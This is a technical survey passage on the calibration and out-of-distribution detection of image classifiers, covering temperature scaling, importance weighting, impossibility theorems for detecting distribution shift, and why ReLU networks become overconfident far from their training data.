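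Training on distorted images can also help, but perhaps only against similar distortions. AugMix, which does this, had the lowest ECE of the methods compared on distorted CIFAR-10 after temperature scaling, at 8.5%. On tissue slides from a hospital outside the training set, its uncorrected ECE was 17.0%, against 12.2% for standard training and 2.4% for FGR. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) introduces a newer training method, EUA-Cal, which had a lower ECE than most of its competitors at every level of distortion on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. AugMix also did well on this kind of test set, so EUA-Cal's results may not carry over to other kinds of shift.

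On some natural shifts, temperature scaling alone removed most of the calibration error. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on satellite photographs from other times and places, it cut the ECE of a standard network from 41.9% to 5.7%. Presumably most of that overconfidence was present before the shift, so a temperature fitted on held-out data could remove it.

FGR helped only slightly when the visual style was new. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet on pictures of household objects in three styles and tested it on a fourth. After temperature scaling, the ECE on the new style was 15.1% with standard training and 13.9% with FGR, compared with about 3% for both on the familiar styles. Accuracy on the new style was only 34% with both methods.

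## Can reliability on unknown inputs be guaranteed?

Each of the methods above helped with some shifts and failed on others. No method can work for every shift, because the training data do not determine the right answers for new kinds of input. A guarantee requires an assumption about how the new inputs relate to the old ones, which the training data cannot provide.

### Two worlds with the same data

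Suppose an expedition photographs an unknown animal on a remote island and gives the photographs to the cat-and-dog network. In one world the animal is a cat, and in another it is a dog. The two worlds are otherwise identical, including the training photographs, their labels and every pixel of the island photographs. Training therefore produces the same network in both worlds, and the network gives the animal the same probability p of being a cat.

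The network is off by 1 − p in the cat world, where the correct probability is 1, and by p in the dog world, where it is 0. These errors add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more. For example, a network that reports 0.9 is off by 0.1 in the cat world and by 0.9 in the dog world. Reporting 0.5 limits the error to 0.5 in both, and no method has a better worst case. Random choices during training don't help, because they produce the same distribution of networks in both worlds.

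More data from familiar inputs doesn't help either. Five million held-out photographs would measure accuracy on those inputs almost exactly, but they would provide no information about the island animal, because both worlds contain all five million.

*Learning to Test* (2026) proves a version of this argument for statistical tests. It constructs two systems that behave identically on all the baseline data but differ elsewhere, so that one satisfies the condition under test and the other violates it. The observed data look the same for both, so any test rejects both equally often. A test that wrongly rejects the good system at most 5% of the time therefore catches the bad one at most 5% of the time.

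### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian would say that 0.5 is the right answer for someone who considers the two worlds equally likely. Over many such islands, about half of the animals would turn out to be cats, so the answer is calibrated on average over both worlds. It also limits the worst-case error, because its Brier score is 0.25 in either world, while "cat, 0.99" scores 0.0001 in the cat world and 0.98 in the dog world.

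This reply depends on the prior, which is the probability the Bayesian gives each world before seeing any data. If nine in ten such animals are cats, a 50% answer is 40 points too low on average. The training data can't correct the prior because they are equally likely in both worlds, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds unchanged.

The average also covers many possible worlds, while a user lives in only one. If a network labels 1,000 photographs of the island animal "cat" with 50% confidence, it is either right every time or wrong every time. Similarly, a hospital with one new scanner benefits little from the fact that its errors would cancel out when averaged with those of other hospitals.

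There is a practical difficulty too. To retreat to 50%, the network must first recognise that the animal is new.

### What unlabelled data can settle

Engineers often have plenty of unlabelled inputs from the new setting. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) suppose that we know the full distribution of inputs and labels in the old setting and of inputs in the new one. They prove that we can then work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data if and only if our assumptions about the shift determine the probability of each label for every new input. If two labellings remain possible, some classifier agrees with one more than with the other, so its accuracy depends on which is true. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard, in general, as finding the best classifier.

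No estimator therefore works for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two bell curves, but photographs taken indoors and outdoors can show the same thing. Suppose half of the old photographs show cats and half show dogs, and 90% of the cats but only 40% of the dogs are indoors. A crude classifier that answers "cat" for every indoor photograph and "dog" for every outdoor one is right 75% of the time. In the new collection, the share of indoor photographs has dropped from 65% to 50%.

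Under covariate shift, an indoor photograph is still as likely to show a cat, and accuracy rises to 77.5%. Under label shift, the mix of classes changes while each class looks the same as before. Cats must then have dropped from half to a fifth of the collection, and accuracy falls to 66%. The unlabelled photographs fit both explanations exactly. Garg and colleagues also propose a practical estimator, but note that it too must fail on some shifts.

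The same difficulty affects domain adaptation, in which a learner builds a classifier for a new setting from labelled data from the old setting and unlabelled data from the new one. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) study three assumptions: that the old and new inputs have similar distributions, that a single classifier available to the learner does well on both, and that the shift is a covariate shift. They prove that success is not guaranteed without both of the first two, even if the other assumptions hold. Covariate shift alone is a weak assumption. The island animal example satisfies it in both worlds, because each photograph has a fixed label that the training data never contradict.

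Even under strong assumptions, a learner may need a great deal of data. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) shows that the required sample can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, although most of the sample can be unlabelled.

### Reweighting the familiar data

With the right assumptions, though, old labels are enough to calculate accuracy in a new setting exactly. Suppose 90% of the old photographs were taken by day and 10% at night, and in the new setting the proportions are reversed. If the network is right on 95% of day photographs and 60% of night photographs in both settings, its overall accuracy falls from 91.5% to 63.5%.

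An engineer can find the second figure without any new labels. Each held-out photograph gets the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

which is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, for day photographs and 0.9/0.1, or 9, for night ones. With 1,000 held-out photographs the calculation runs as follows.

| Type | Photographs | Correct | Weight | Weighted photographs | Weighted correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (day) | 900 | 855 | 0.11 | 100 | 95 |
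| B (night) | 100 | 60 | 9 | 900 | 540 |
| Total | 1,000 | 915 | | 1,000 | 635 |

The weighted accuracy is 635/1,000, or 63.5%. Weighting makes the estimate less precise because 100 night photographs now carry nine tenths of the weight. The standard error rises from 0.9 to 4.4 points, about the same as it would be with 120 labelled photographs from the new setting.

If the old collection has no night photographs, their weight is 0.9 divided by zero. The network's accuracy at night could be anything from 0% to 100%, so its overall accuracy could be anything from 9.5% to 99.5%. A program that skips the missing type and averages over the day photographs would report 95%. For this reason, Garg and colleagues require the new inputs to lie within the range of the old ones. Ben David and colleagues show that reweighting the training examples can greatly improve the result on one task and ruin it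 on another, even when a learner can't tell the two tasks apart from its data.

A different kind of guarantee bounds the error on new data without any reweighting. Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, ask when a classifier trained on one source should do well on another. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a bound from this line of work. Apart from a term for finite training data, it is

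new error ≤ old error + difference in labelling + distance between the input distributions.

The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same group of inputs. In the day-and-night example it is 0.8, so the upper bound on the error is 8.5% + 80%, or 88.5%, while the true error is 36.5%. If the old and new inputs don't overlap, the distance is 1 and the bound is at least 100%, so it doesn't rule out any error rate.

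### Where the weights come from

The engineer doesn't know the two distributions, so the weights have to be estimated from samples. In *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020) mix equal numbers of old and new inputs and train a second classifier to predict which set each came from. If g(x) is the probability that x came from the old set, then g(x) = 1/(1 + w(x)), so w(x) = 1/g(x) − 1. For a night photograph, g is 0.1, so the weight is 9.

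Small errors matter when g is small. If the second classifier outputs 0.05 instead of 0.1, the weight becomes 19 instead of 9. In the bound that Park and colleagues prove, the term for this classifier's squared error has a factor of (1 + U)⁴, where U is the largest weight allowed. For U = 9, the factor is 10,000.

Park and colleagues keep the weights small by comparing features instead of raw images and training the features so that old and new inputs are hard to tell apart. This can reduce the variance, but it can't supply missing labels. If the old set has no night photographs and the features make night photographs look like daytime ones, the weights will be close to 1 and the method will estimate the same accuracy for night photographs as for daytime ones.

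### Weighted calibration and weighted prediction sets

The same weights can correct confidence. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, prove that the weighted calibration loss on old data equals, on average, the ordinary loss on new data. For temperature scaling, the engineer therefore minimises

L(T) = −Σᵢ w(xᵢ) log softmax(zᵢ / T)[yᵢ].

In the earlier example of the camera with a poor lens, badly blurred photographs needed a temperature of 6.9. If the held-out set contains a few such photographs, giving them large weights moves the temperature towards 6.9. If it contains none, no choice of weights will do this.

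Pampari and Ermon tested the method on a network trained on one collection of handwritten digits and adapted to another, on which the network was right 70% of the time. Ordinary temperature scaling left it miscalibrated, while the weighted version worked almost as well as calibrating with labels from the new collection. They also show that the variance of the weighted loss can grow as the old and new distributions become more different.

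Gupta and colleagues prove a guarantee for weighted histogram binning, in which each bin's new output is the weighted average of its labels. The guarantee holds if the weights are known and bounded. With unlimited data, it also holds if the engineer can estimate the weights consistently. If the weights are unknown and arbitrarily badly behaved, they call the problem "hopeless". Their error bound grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest weights. In the day-and-night example that ratio is 81 and its square is 6,561, but the standard error of the accuracy estimate rose only fivefold, so the bound is very pessimistic there.

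Conformal prediction also has a weighted version. Gupta and colleagues mention earlier work that built such sets for numerical predictions with known weights, and the idea carries over to classes. The ordinary method treats the new example as equally likely to take any place among the held-out scores. Under covariate shift, the chance that a particular example is the new one is proportional to its weight. The i-th held-out score therefore gets the share

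w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x_new)),

and the new example's own share goes to an infinite score. The threshold q is the lowest score at which the accumulated shares reach 1 − α. Coverage on the new distribution is then at least 1 − α on average. In the earlier example, coverage fell from 90% to 82.5% when hard photographs rose from a fifth of the total to half. Weights of 2.5 for hard photographs and 0.625 for easy ones would raise the threshold until average coverage was back at 90%.

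The method also gives a sensible result when the held-out data contain too few examples similar to the new input. Suppose only one of 1,000 held-out photographs was taken at night, so that each night photograph has a weight of 900. A new night photograph then takes 47% of the total weight. Since this exceeds the tolerated 10%, the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every class, in this case cat and dog. That set is useless as a prediction, but it is correct because a single night example is too little evidence to rule out either class.

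### Can a detector be guaranteed?

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when a detector can learn to flag inputs like the aeroplane from familiar data alone. The detector learns a rule that either assigns an input to a known class or marks it as OOD. Detection is learnable for a collection of distributions if some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest its class of rules allows as the training set grows. The same algorithm must achieve this for any familiar and OOD distributions in the collection.

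A necessary condition is that one rule can be nearly the best on familiar inputs and nearly the best on OOD inputs at once. Fang and colleagues write it as

min R_α = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out,

where R_in and R_out are a rule's errors on familiar and OOD inputs, α is the share of OOD inputs, R_α is the combined error, and each minimum is over all the rules (strictly, it is an infimum). Overlap breaks the condition. If a husky and a wolf can produce the same photograph, a rule that accepts it is wrong about the wolf and a rule that flags it is wrong about the husky. Accepting everything and flagging everything each solve half of the problem, but no rule solves both halves. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is not learnable over all distributions, for any class containing at least two different ways of dividing inputs into familiar and OOD.

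Detection can fail even when familiar and OOD inputs don't overlap. Their next theorem concerns rules with a finite VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can divide in every possible way. A finite VC dimension normally guarantees that a classifier can learn from labelled data, but detection still fails if the rules can accept infinitely many inputs and every input is flagged by at least one rule. An input between two training photographs may be a familiar one that the sample missed, or it may be OOD, and familiar data alone aren't always enough to tell which. Similar theorems hold when AUROC is the measure.

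Fang and colleagues also identify cases in which detection is learnable. For ordinary fully connected networks and non-overlapping distributions, it is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but even a 32 by 32 pixel colour image can take about 10⁷³⁹⁸ values, so the result has little practical use. A more useful result covers bounded inputs and finitely many possible familiar distributions. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each of those distributions, a single rule is nearly the best both on familiar inputs and against every OOD distribution that may accompany it. Far-OOD images, which differ clearly from familiar ones in class and style, can meet this condition.

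### A weaker guarantee

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of success from uniform to non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability requires one sample size, fixed in advance, to suffice for every distribution in the collection. Non-uniform learnability lets the algorithm keep drawing familiar examples until it has enough, so the number of examples may depend on the distribution. The table gives their results for distributions that don't overlap.

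| Further assumption | Uniformly learnable? | Non-uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Known minimum gap between familiar and OOD inputs | If the familiar region has a known maximum size | Yes |
| Familiar or OOD density with a known degree of smoothness | If the familiar region has a known maximum size | Yes |
| Convex familiar region, in two or more dimensions | No | No |
| Convex familiar region and a continuous familiar distribution | No, in two or more dimensions | Yes |

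The result in the first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is sufficient when a perfect rule exists. Garov and Chaudhuri also show that, without further assumptions, no algorithm keeps its expected error below α(1 − α) on every such pair of distributions. When 10% of inputs are OOD, this bound is 9%. A detector that accepts everything has an error of 10%, so the best worst-case guarantee is at most one percentage point better than having no detector.

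When the gap distance τ is known, the algorithm accepts an input if some training example lies within τ of it, and flags it otherwise. It never accepts an OOD input, because no OOD input lies that close to a familiar one. At first it also flags many familiar inputs, but it flags fewer as training examples accumulate.

A convex region contains the straight line between any two of its points, so the algorithm can accept everything that lies between its training examples. This fails if nearly all familiar inputs lie on the edge of a circle, because the polygon formed by any number of sampled points misses almost all of the edge. Requiring a continuous distribution rules this case out.

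These guarantees may need a very large number of examples before they become useful. If familiar photographs vary in 20 independent ways, and the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is about a tenth of the range in each, covering the familiar region takes about 10²⁰ examples. The engineer must also know the size of the gap and choose a distance measure under which the gap exists. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do better in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties. That is plausible, but then a good benchmark result is only known to hold for data with those properties.

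### Drift or intruders?

A detector that receives only a stream of unlabelled inputs cannot always tell harmless drift from real outliers. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compares a stream in which familiar data have drifted harmlessly with one that contains real outliers resembling the rarest familiar inputs. The two streams can have exactly the same distribution.

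Suppose the detector may raise false alarms on at most 10% of familiar inputs, and 50 of 1,000 inputs are outliers that look like the most unusual tenth of familiar data. That unusual region contains the 50 outliers and 95 of the 950 familiar inputs, or 145 in all. If the detector knew that the outliers were real, it could flag all 145 and catch every one of them within its limit. But in the drift world all 1,000 inputs are familiar, so it may flag only 100. It can't tell the 145 apart, so it catches at most 100/145, or 69%, of the outliers. With a false-alarm limit α and an outlier share π, the ceiling is

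α / (π + α(1 − π)).

This kind of drift is common enough to matter. Across 96 combinations of data and network, Balachandran found that thresholds set to give 10% false alarms on training data gave 19.4% on familiar test data. A correction that used no labels brought false alarms below 10%, but it kept a median of only 67% of the detections an ideal threshold would have made. The ceiling is a worst case, and outliers unlike any familiar input are easier to detect.

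### Why a perfect density model is not enough

A natural alternative is to model the familiar inputs directly. A generative model, which learns to produce new examples like its training data, can often report a density p(x), roughly how common inputs near x are. The detector then flags inputs with low density. But by Bayes' rule, the odds that x is OOD are

[α / (1 − α)] × p(x given OOD) / p(x).

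As Li and colleagues point out, judging whether an input is OOD requires comparing its density among OOD data with its density among familiar data, and p(x) gives only the latter. An input that is rare among familiar data but even rarer among OOD data is probably familiar.

Their one-dimensional example draws familiar data from a normal distribution centred on 0 and OOD data from one centred on 2, both with variance 1. The ratio of the OOD density to the familiar density is exp(2x − 2), which rises with x, so the best detector flags large values and has an AUROC of 0.921. A detector that uses the exact density of the familiar data has an AUROC of 0.855. That density is highest at 0 and falls equally on both sides, so the detector gives −3 a higher OOD score than 2. But 2 is 7.4 times as likely under the OOD distribution as under the familiar one, while −3 is about 3,000 times as likely under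 the familiar one.

A worse model of the familiar data can be a better detector. If the model wrongly centres its curve on −1, the AUROC rises to 0.919, and it approaches 0.921 as the centre moves towards minus infinity. The AUROC improves only because the OOD data lie on the right. If they were centred on −2, the model centred on −1 would have an AUROC of 0.5, while the exact density would still have 0.855. The exact density is not the best detector in either case, but someone who doesn't know where the OOD data lie has reason to prefer it.

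Density also depends on how the input is measured. Suppose brightness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a density of 1 everywhere. If the engineer records the square of the brightness instead, an image with brightness 0.1 has a density of 5 and one with brightness 0.9 has a density of 0.56. The images are the same, but the brighter one now looks nine times as unusual as the other. The ratio of two distributions' densities at the same image does not change when the brightness is squared.

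In high dimensions, the densest point can be quite unlike any real example. Suppose each familiar input is a list of 3,072 numbers, as many as in a small colour photograph, drawn independently from a bell curve centred on 0. A list of zeros has a density about e¹⁵³⁶ times that of a typical input, yet no sample will ever look like it. Such effects may help explain why, in several earlier studies that Li and colleagues cite, generative models gave images from a different dataset a higher likelihood than images like their own training data.

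Li and colleagues found further signs that modelling data well and detecting OOD inputs are different aims. When they fitted bell curves to the features of an ImageNet network and then made the fit steadily worse, detection steadily improved. Among generative models trained on celebrity photographs, those that modelled faces better were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. These experiments used particular datasets, and some failures may come from the models. If OOD inputs never occur among familiar data, the exact density at those inputs can be zero, and a detector using that density could flag them all. But a finite training set can't establish that the density is zero without assumptions like those in Garov and Chaudhuri's table.

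A detector that reduces each input to one number also cannot detect every change in distribution if different inputs can share a score. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) restates a theorem from 2021 that, under this condition, some other distribution produces exactly the same scores as the familiar one. For instance, if grey cats and ginger cats score alike, a stream with only grey cats gives the same scores as the usual mixture. The undetected change can be harmless, as it is here, so the theorem doesn't show that practical detectors miss dangerous inputs.

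### Which limits apply to ensembles

The two-world argument applies to any number of networks. If ten networks learn from the same photographs, they give the same ten answers about the island animal in both worlds, so their average is also the same in both and serves as another value of p. The theorems on accuracy estimation and domain adaptation hold for every method that lacks labels from the new setting. Fang and colleagues define a learning algorithm as any procedure that turns a training set into a rule, which includes training an ensemble. Balachandran's ceiling also covers every procedure without labels.

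The limits of density models and single scores are narrower, because ensembles of classifiers don't rely on p(x) and a second score can separate distributions that the first can't. An ensemble may also give the cautious answer more often than a single network. If five members predict "cat" and five predict "dog", the average is near 0.5, the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss. But disagreement isn't guaranteed, and all ten members could predict "cat" with 95% confidence.

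Li and colleagues argue that, as familiar training data accumulate, the plausible networks disagree less and epistemic uncertainty about the labels shrinks, even though new kinds of input are as unfamiliar as before. They tested this on three classes of photograph with a Bayesian output layer, which averages over many plausible sets of weights. As the training set grew, the layer got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and its performance approached that of an ordinary network.

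Labels from the new setting remove the ambiguity. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists seven hardness results. The five that prove impossibility all concern learners without such labels. The two that allow labels concern estimation and the amount of data needed. One correct label is enough to tell whether the island animal is a cat or a dog. For a new camera, labelling 100 randomly chosen photographs is enough to estimate the network's accuracy with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, whatever the shift.

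## How confident is a network far from its training data?

No method can be right about every new kind of input, but a network could have low confidence on inputs unlike its training data. Whether ordinary networks do depends on how the input differs. Multiplying every number in an input by an ever larger factor almost always makes the confidence of a very common type of network approach 100%. On the blurred, redrawn or otherwise altered images that researchers usually test, confidence tends to fall, though often not far enough.

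### Why confidence grows along a ray

Many networks consist of ReLU units (rectified linear units). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any given input, each unit is therefore either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network is a chain of weighted sums, which collapses into a single one. The logits are then

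f(x) = Vx + a,

where the matrix V and the list of constants a depend only on which units are on.

Inputs with the same on-off pattern form a convex region with flat sides, so a straight line that leaves the region can never return. N units have at most 2ᴺ patterns, so there are finitely many regions. A ray from the origin (the all-zero input) can therefore cross only finitely many boundaries. After the last one, it stays in a single region, where one formula gives the logits.

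Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, use this to prove what happens to confidence. Let tx be the input x with every number multiplied by t. In the last region, the gap between the logits of classes k and l is

fₖ(tx) − fₗ(tx) = t(vₖ − vₗ)·x + (aₖ − aₗ),

where vₖ is the row of V for class k. The second part is constant, while the first grows in proportion to t. The class with the largest vₖ·x pulls away from all the others, and its softmax probability tends to 1. The theorem holds for almost every x, provided that no region's V has two identical rows. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition, which a normally trained network would hardly ever violate. The theorem also covers convolutional and residual networks, as long as their activations are piecewise linear.

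Suppose the cat-and-dog network gives some input a logit gap of 0.5, which means 62% confidence. If the constants are negligible and the ray has reached its last region, the gap ten times further out is 5 and the confidence is 99.3%, even though the input is no more like a cat or a dog than before.

With a higher temperature, the network still becomes overconfident, only further from the training data. With T = 10, the gap of 5 shrinks back to 0.5, but a hundred times further out the gap is 50, which divided by 10 is 5, and the confidence is 99.3% again. Such a high temperature would also make the network underconfident on familiar photographs, as in the earlier example of the camera with a poor lens. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) shows a similar weakness in several more elaborate measures of uncertainty, including some computed from multiple ReLU networks. These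 measures settle at fixed values as the inputs become extreme, so they stop responding to distance.

Not every classifier behaves this way. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes each logit from the distances between the input and the N training examples:

fₖ(x) = Σᵢ cₖᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²).

Every term vanishes far from the data, so all the logits approach zero and the probabilities become equal. The second theorem of Hein and colleagues gives the distance at which this happens. With K classes, every probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance d to the nearest training example satisfies

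d² ≥ (1/γ) ln(A / ln(1 + Kε)),

where A is the largest total difference between the coefficients of two classes. For two classes with γ = 1 and A = 10, a distance of 2.5 is enough to keep confidence below 51%. Hein and colleagues called it a very important open problem to obtain a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks.

### Smooth units and normalisation

Many newer networks use GELU units, which are smooth versions of ReLU that grow in one direction and flatten in the other. A network of them can still grow without limit on both sides of its training data, because some units grow to the left and others to the right. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) found this in 14 of 15 small GELU networks trained on the curve x² between −3 and 3. A network of sigmoid units, which are bounded in both directions, levelled off. These networks predicted numbers instead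 of classes, but logits that grow in the same way would also drive confidence towards 1.

Layer normalisation has a stronger effect. For each input, it subtracts the mean of a layer's outputs and divides by their standard deviation, which removes their overall size. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that in the limit of infinite width, one such layer anywhere in a fully connected network keeps the expected output bounded, however far the input is from the training data. Without one, some training sets lead to unbounded outputs. They also trained small finite networks on proteins below a certain surface area and tested them on larger ones. The networks with layer normalisation explained 50% of the variance in the quantity they predicted, compared with 31% for the network without it. On proteins like those in training, the two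 types did about equally well.

Bounded logits prevent confidence from tending to exactly 1, but it can still settle at, say, 99.3%. Suppose the output layer receives 512 normalised features. The feature vector has length √512, or about 22.6, so if the weights of two classes differ by a vector of length 1, the logit gap can be as large as 22.6. Along a ray, the normalised features approach fixed values, so confidence does too. Batch normalisation doesn't even bound the logits, because it rescales features with statistics from the training data, as Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*.

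### Photographs have a limited range

The theorem applies only when inputs can grow without limit. Some data come close to this, such as a blood test result entered in the wrong unit and therefore a thousand times too large. Pixel values, however, are confined to the range from 0 to 1. Multiplying a photograph by t brightens it, but once its brightest pixel exceeds 1, it is no longer a valid image. Hein and colleagues state this limitation.

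They also multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. They then clipped the pixel values to the valid range. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped images, depending on the network, still received more than 95% confidence. At a factor of 8.1, about seven in eight of the values in a clipped image are at their maximum, so it is nearly white. The theorem doesn't apply to clipped images, but its method of scaling up an input is an easy way to find valid images on which the network is badly overconfident.

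### Drift towards a constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found nearly the opposite on more typical test data. As inputs became less familiar, the networks' predictions moved towards the best constant guess, which is the single prediction that minimises average training loss when used for every input. For a classifier trained in the usual way, this guess is the class frequencies in the training data. It is 50% each if there are equal numbers of cats and dogs, but 90% dog if there are nine dogs for every cat, so moving towards it doesn't always mean low confidence.

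Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted versions.

| Training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Artificially distorted photographs |
| ImageNet (200 classes) | Artistic renditions; sketches |
| OfficeHome, product pictures | Photographs, clip art and artworks of the same objects |
| Living-17, animals | New subtypes of the same animals |
| Non-living-26, objects | New subtypes of the same objects |
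| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users |
| Skin lesion images | Patients from other countries |
| UTKFace, faces labelled with age | Blurred faces |

The shift was measured with a simple classifier trained to tell training inputs from shifted ones. For images, this was a linear classifier on the features of a separate network trained on ImageNet. The score was the average probability the classifier gave to "shifted" on the shifted inputs. A score of 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

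They measured drift by the distance between the network's prediction and the constant guess. For classifiers this was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ),

where pₖ is the network's probability for class k and qₖ is the share of that class in the training data. With two equally common classes, a confidence of 95% gives a distance of 0.49 and a confidence of 60% gives 0.02. Across image and text data, the distance tended to fall as the shift score rose. The pattern also held for networks that predict a number together with its uncertainty. Their predicted uncertainty grew with the shift, so the effect isn't simply that all outputs shrink.

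Kang and colleagues describe weaknesses in both measures. A test set that contains only one familiar kind of photograph, such as tabby cats, would get a high shift score because it is easy to tell from the full training set, even though the network may handle it well. The distances are comparable only when the test sets contain a similar mix of labels. For the Amazon data, Kang and colleagues kept only the shifted reviews that the classifier got wrong. Wrong answers usually have lower confidence than right ones even on familiar data, so this selection may explain part of the drift there.

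### Why features shrink

Kang and colleagues' proposed explanation is that a trained layer responds strongly to only a few directions in its input space, the ones that mattered for the training data. They suggest that features from unfamiliar images lie less along these directions, so each layer passes on a weaker signal. In networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the later layers' response to their inputs shrank steadily as the team rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs. An ImageNet network showed the same trend on sketches and renditions.

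The biases don't depend on the input, so they dominate the output when the signal is weak. To find the output from the biases alone, Kang and colleagues set the signal at a late layer to zero, and the result closely matched the constant guess. In the cat-and-dog network with balanced classes, confidence would fall from 95% to 57% if a weaker signal reduced the logit gap from 3 to 0.3.

Kang and colleagues also prove a version of this for simplified ReLU networks. Training deep networks of this kind tends to produce weights that respond to very few directions, so the output becomes small if an input's features lie outside those directions. The measurements support the hypothesis that the features of unfamiliar inputs do lie outside them, but the proof doesn't establish it.

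Predictions do not drift towards the constant guess when unfamiliar inputs produce strong features. Kang and colleagues altered handwritten digits with an adversarial method, which changes each pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error. The altered digits produced larger features than the originals, and the predictions on them were further from the constant guess. For the network that estimates age from faces, blurring moved predictions towards the constant guess, but scattering random bright and dark pixels over the faces moved them away and raised the estimated age. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

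### How both findings can be true

The same ReLU network can show both behaviours, because Hein and colleagues scale an input up without limit, while Kang and colleagues change its content and keep its size roughly normal. Suppose an unfamiliar image produces weak features and a logit gap of only 0.2, which means 55% confidence. Under the same simplifications as before, multiplying the image by 25 raises the gap to 5 and the confidence to 99.3%, so weak features delay high confidence as the image is scaled up but don't prevent it.

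Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two findings differently. They attribute unlimited growth only to networks that predict unbounded numbers without normalisation, and note that softmax outputs cannot diverge. The probabilities are bounded, but the logits behind them can still grow without limit, and then the largest probability tends to 1. The result of Hein and colleagues therefore still applies to ReLU classifiers with a softmax output.

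Their own figures suggest that the drift is often small. A CIFAR-10 network's average confidence was 94.9% on familiar test photographs, 76.4% on photographs from CIFAR-100 and 82.5% on noise. Confidence fell on both unfamiliar sets, as Kang and colleagues would predict, but it stayed far above 10%, the constant guess for ten equally common classes. It was also higher on noise than on real photographs of other objects. Drift doesn't imply good calibration. In the tests by Su and colleagues described earlier, confidence fell on new subtypes, but accuracy fell almost three times as far.

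Neither finding helps much in predicting confidence on near-OOD inputs. These inputs have normal magnitude, so the limit along a ray is irrelevant, and they may activate the learned features as strongly as familiar inputs do. A wolf, for example, has the ears, muzzle and fur that the cat-and-dog network uses to recognise dogs. Kang and colleagues also tested only shifts that kept the original labels, which excludes new classes such as wolves or aeroplanes.

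### Tests on newer image models

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) tested larger and newer networks on both kinds of input. They built a dataset, NINCO, of 5,879 photographs in 64 classes, checking that each contained no object from ImageNet's thousand classes. They also made simple synthetic images, such as plain black, white or grey, which a camera fault could produce.

A Vision Transformer and two versions of ConvNeXt gave all the black, white and grey images confidence below the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar photographs. But the ConvNeXt version trained only on ImageNet gave high confidence to 60.5% of one type of synthetic image. Detectors that measure distances between features instead of confidence sometimes did much worse, and one accepted every black image when used with either ConvNeXt version.

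The natural photographs were harder to detect as unfamiliar. The study's best detector, which uses feature distances, accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals and 84% of the doughnuts as familiar when applied to the Vision Transformer. The network often mistook the fur seals for sea lions and confused the doughnuts with bagels. A similar network whose training classes included fur seals classified them correctly 92% of the time, so they can be told apart from sea lions.

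*How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (Müller and Hein, 2024) found the same contrast in a larger collection of 296 Vision Transformers. The paper used the largest logit as the familiarity score for the networks pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, with about 21,000 classes. At the usual threshold, these networks accepted almost none of the synthetic images but between 45% and 60% of the NINCO photographs. For modern image models, then, plainly unfamiliar inputs are often the easier ones to flag, at least while pixel values stay in their normal range.

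### Training on noise and its neighbours

Since no temperature can remove the overconfidence, Hein and colleagues changed the training. In their simpler method, half of each training batch consists of blurred noise, and the network learns to give equal probabilities to all classes on it. This lowers confidence on the noise but leaves it high on many images close by. Their second method therefore searches the neighbourhood of each noise image Z for the image u on which the network is most confident, and lowers confidence there. It minimises

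(average loss on labelled images) + λ E[max over u of maxₖ ln pₖ(u)],

where u may differ from Z by at most 0.3 in any pixel value, E is the average over noise images and λ sets the weight of the second term. Each search takes 40 steps, so this training is much slower. The table gives average confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Standard training | Noise | Noise and worst-case neighbours |
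|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Worst-case neighbours of noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
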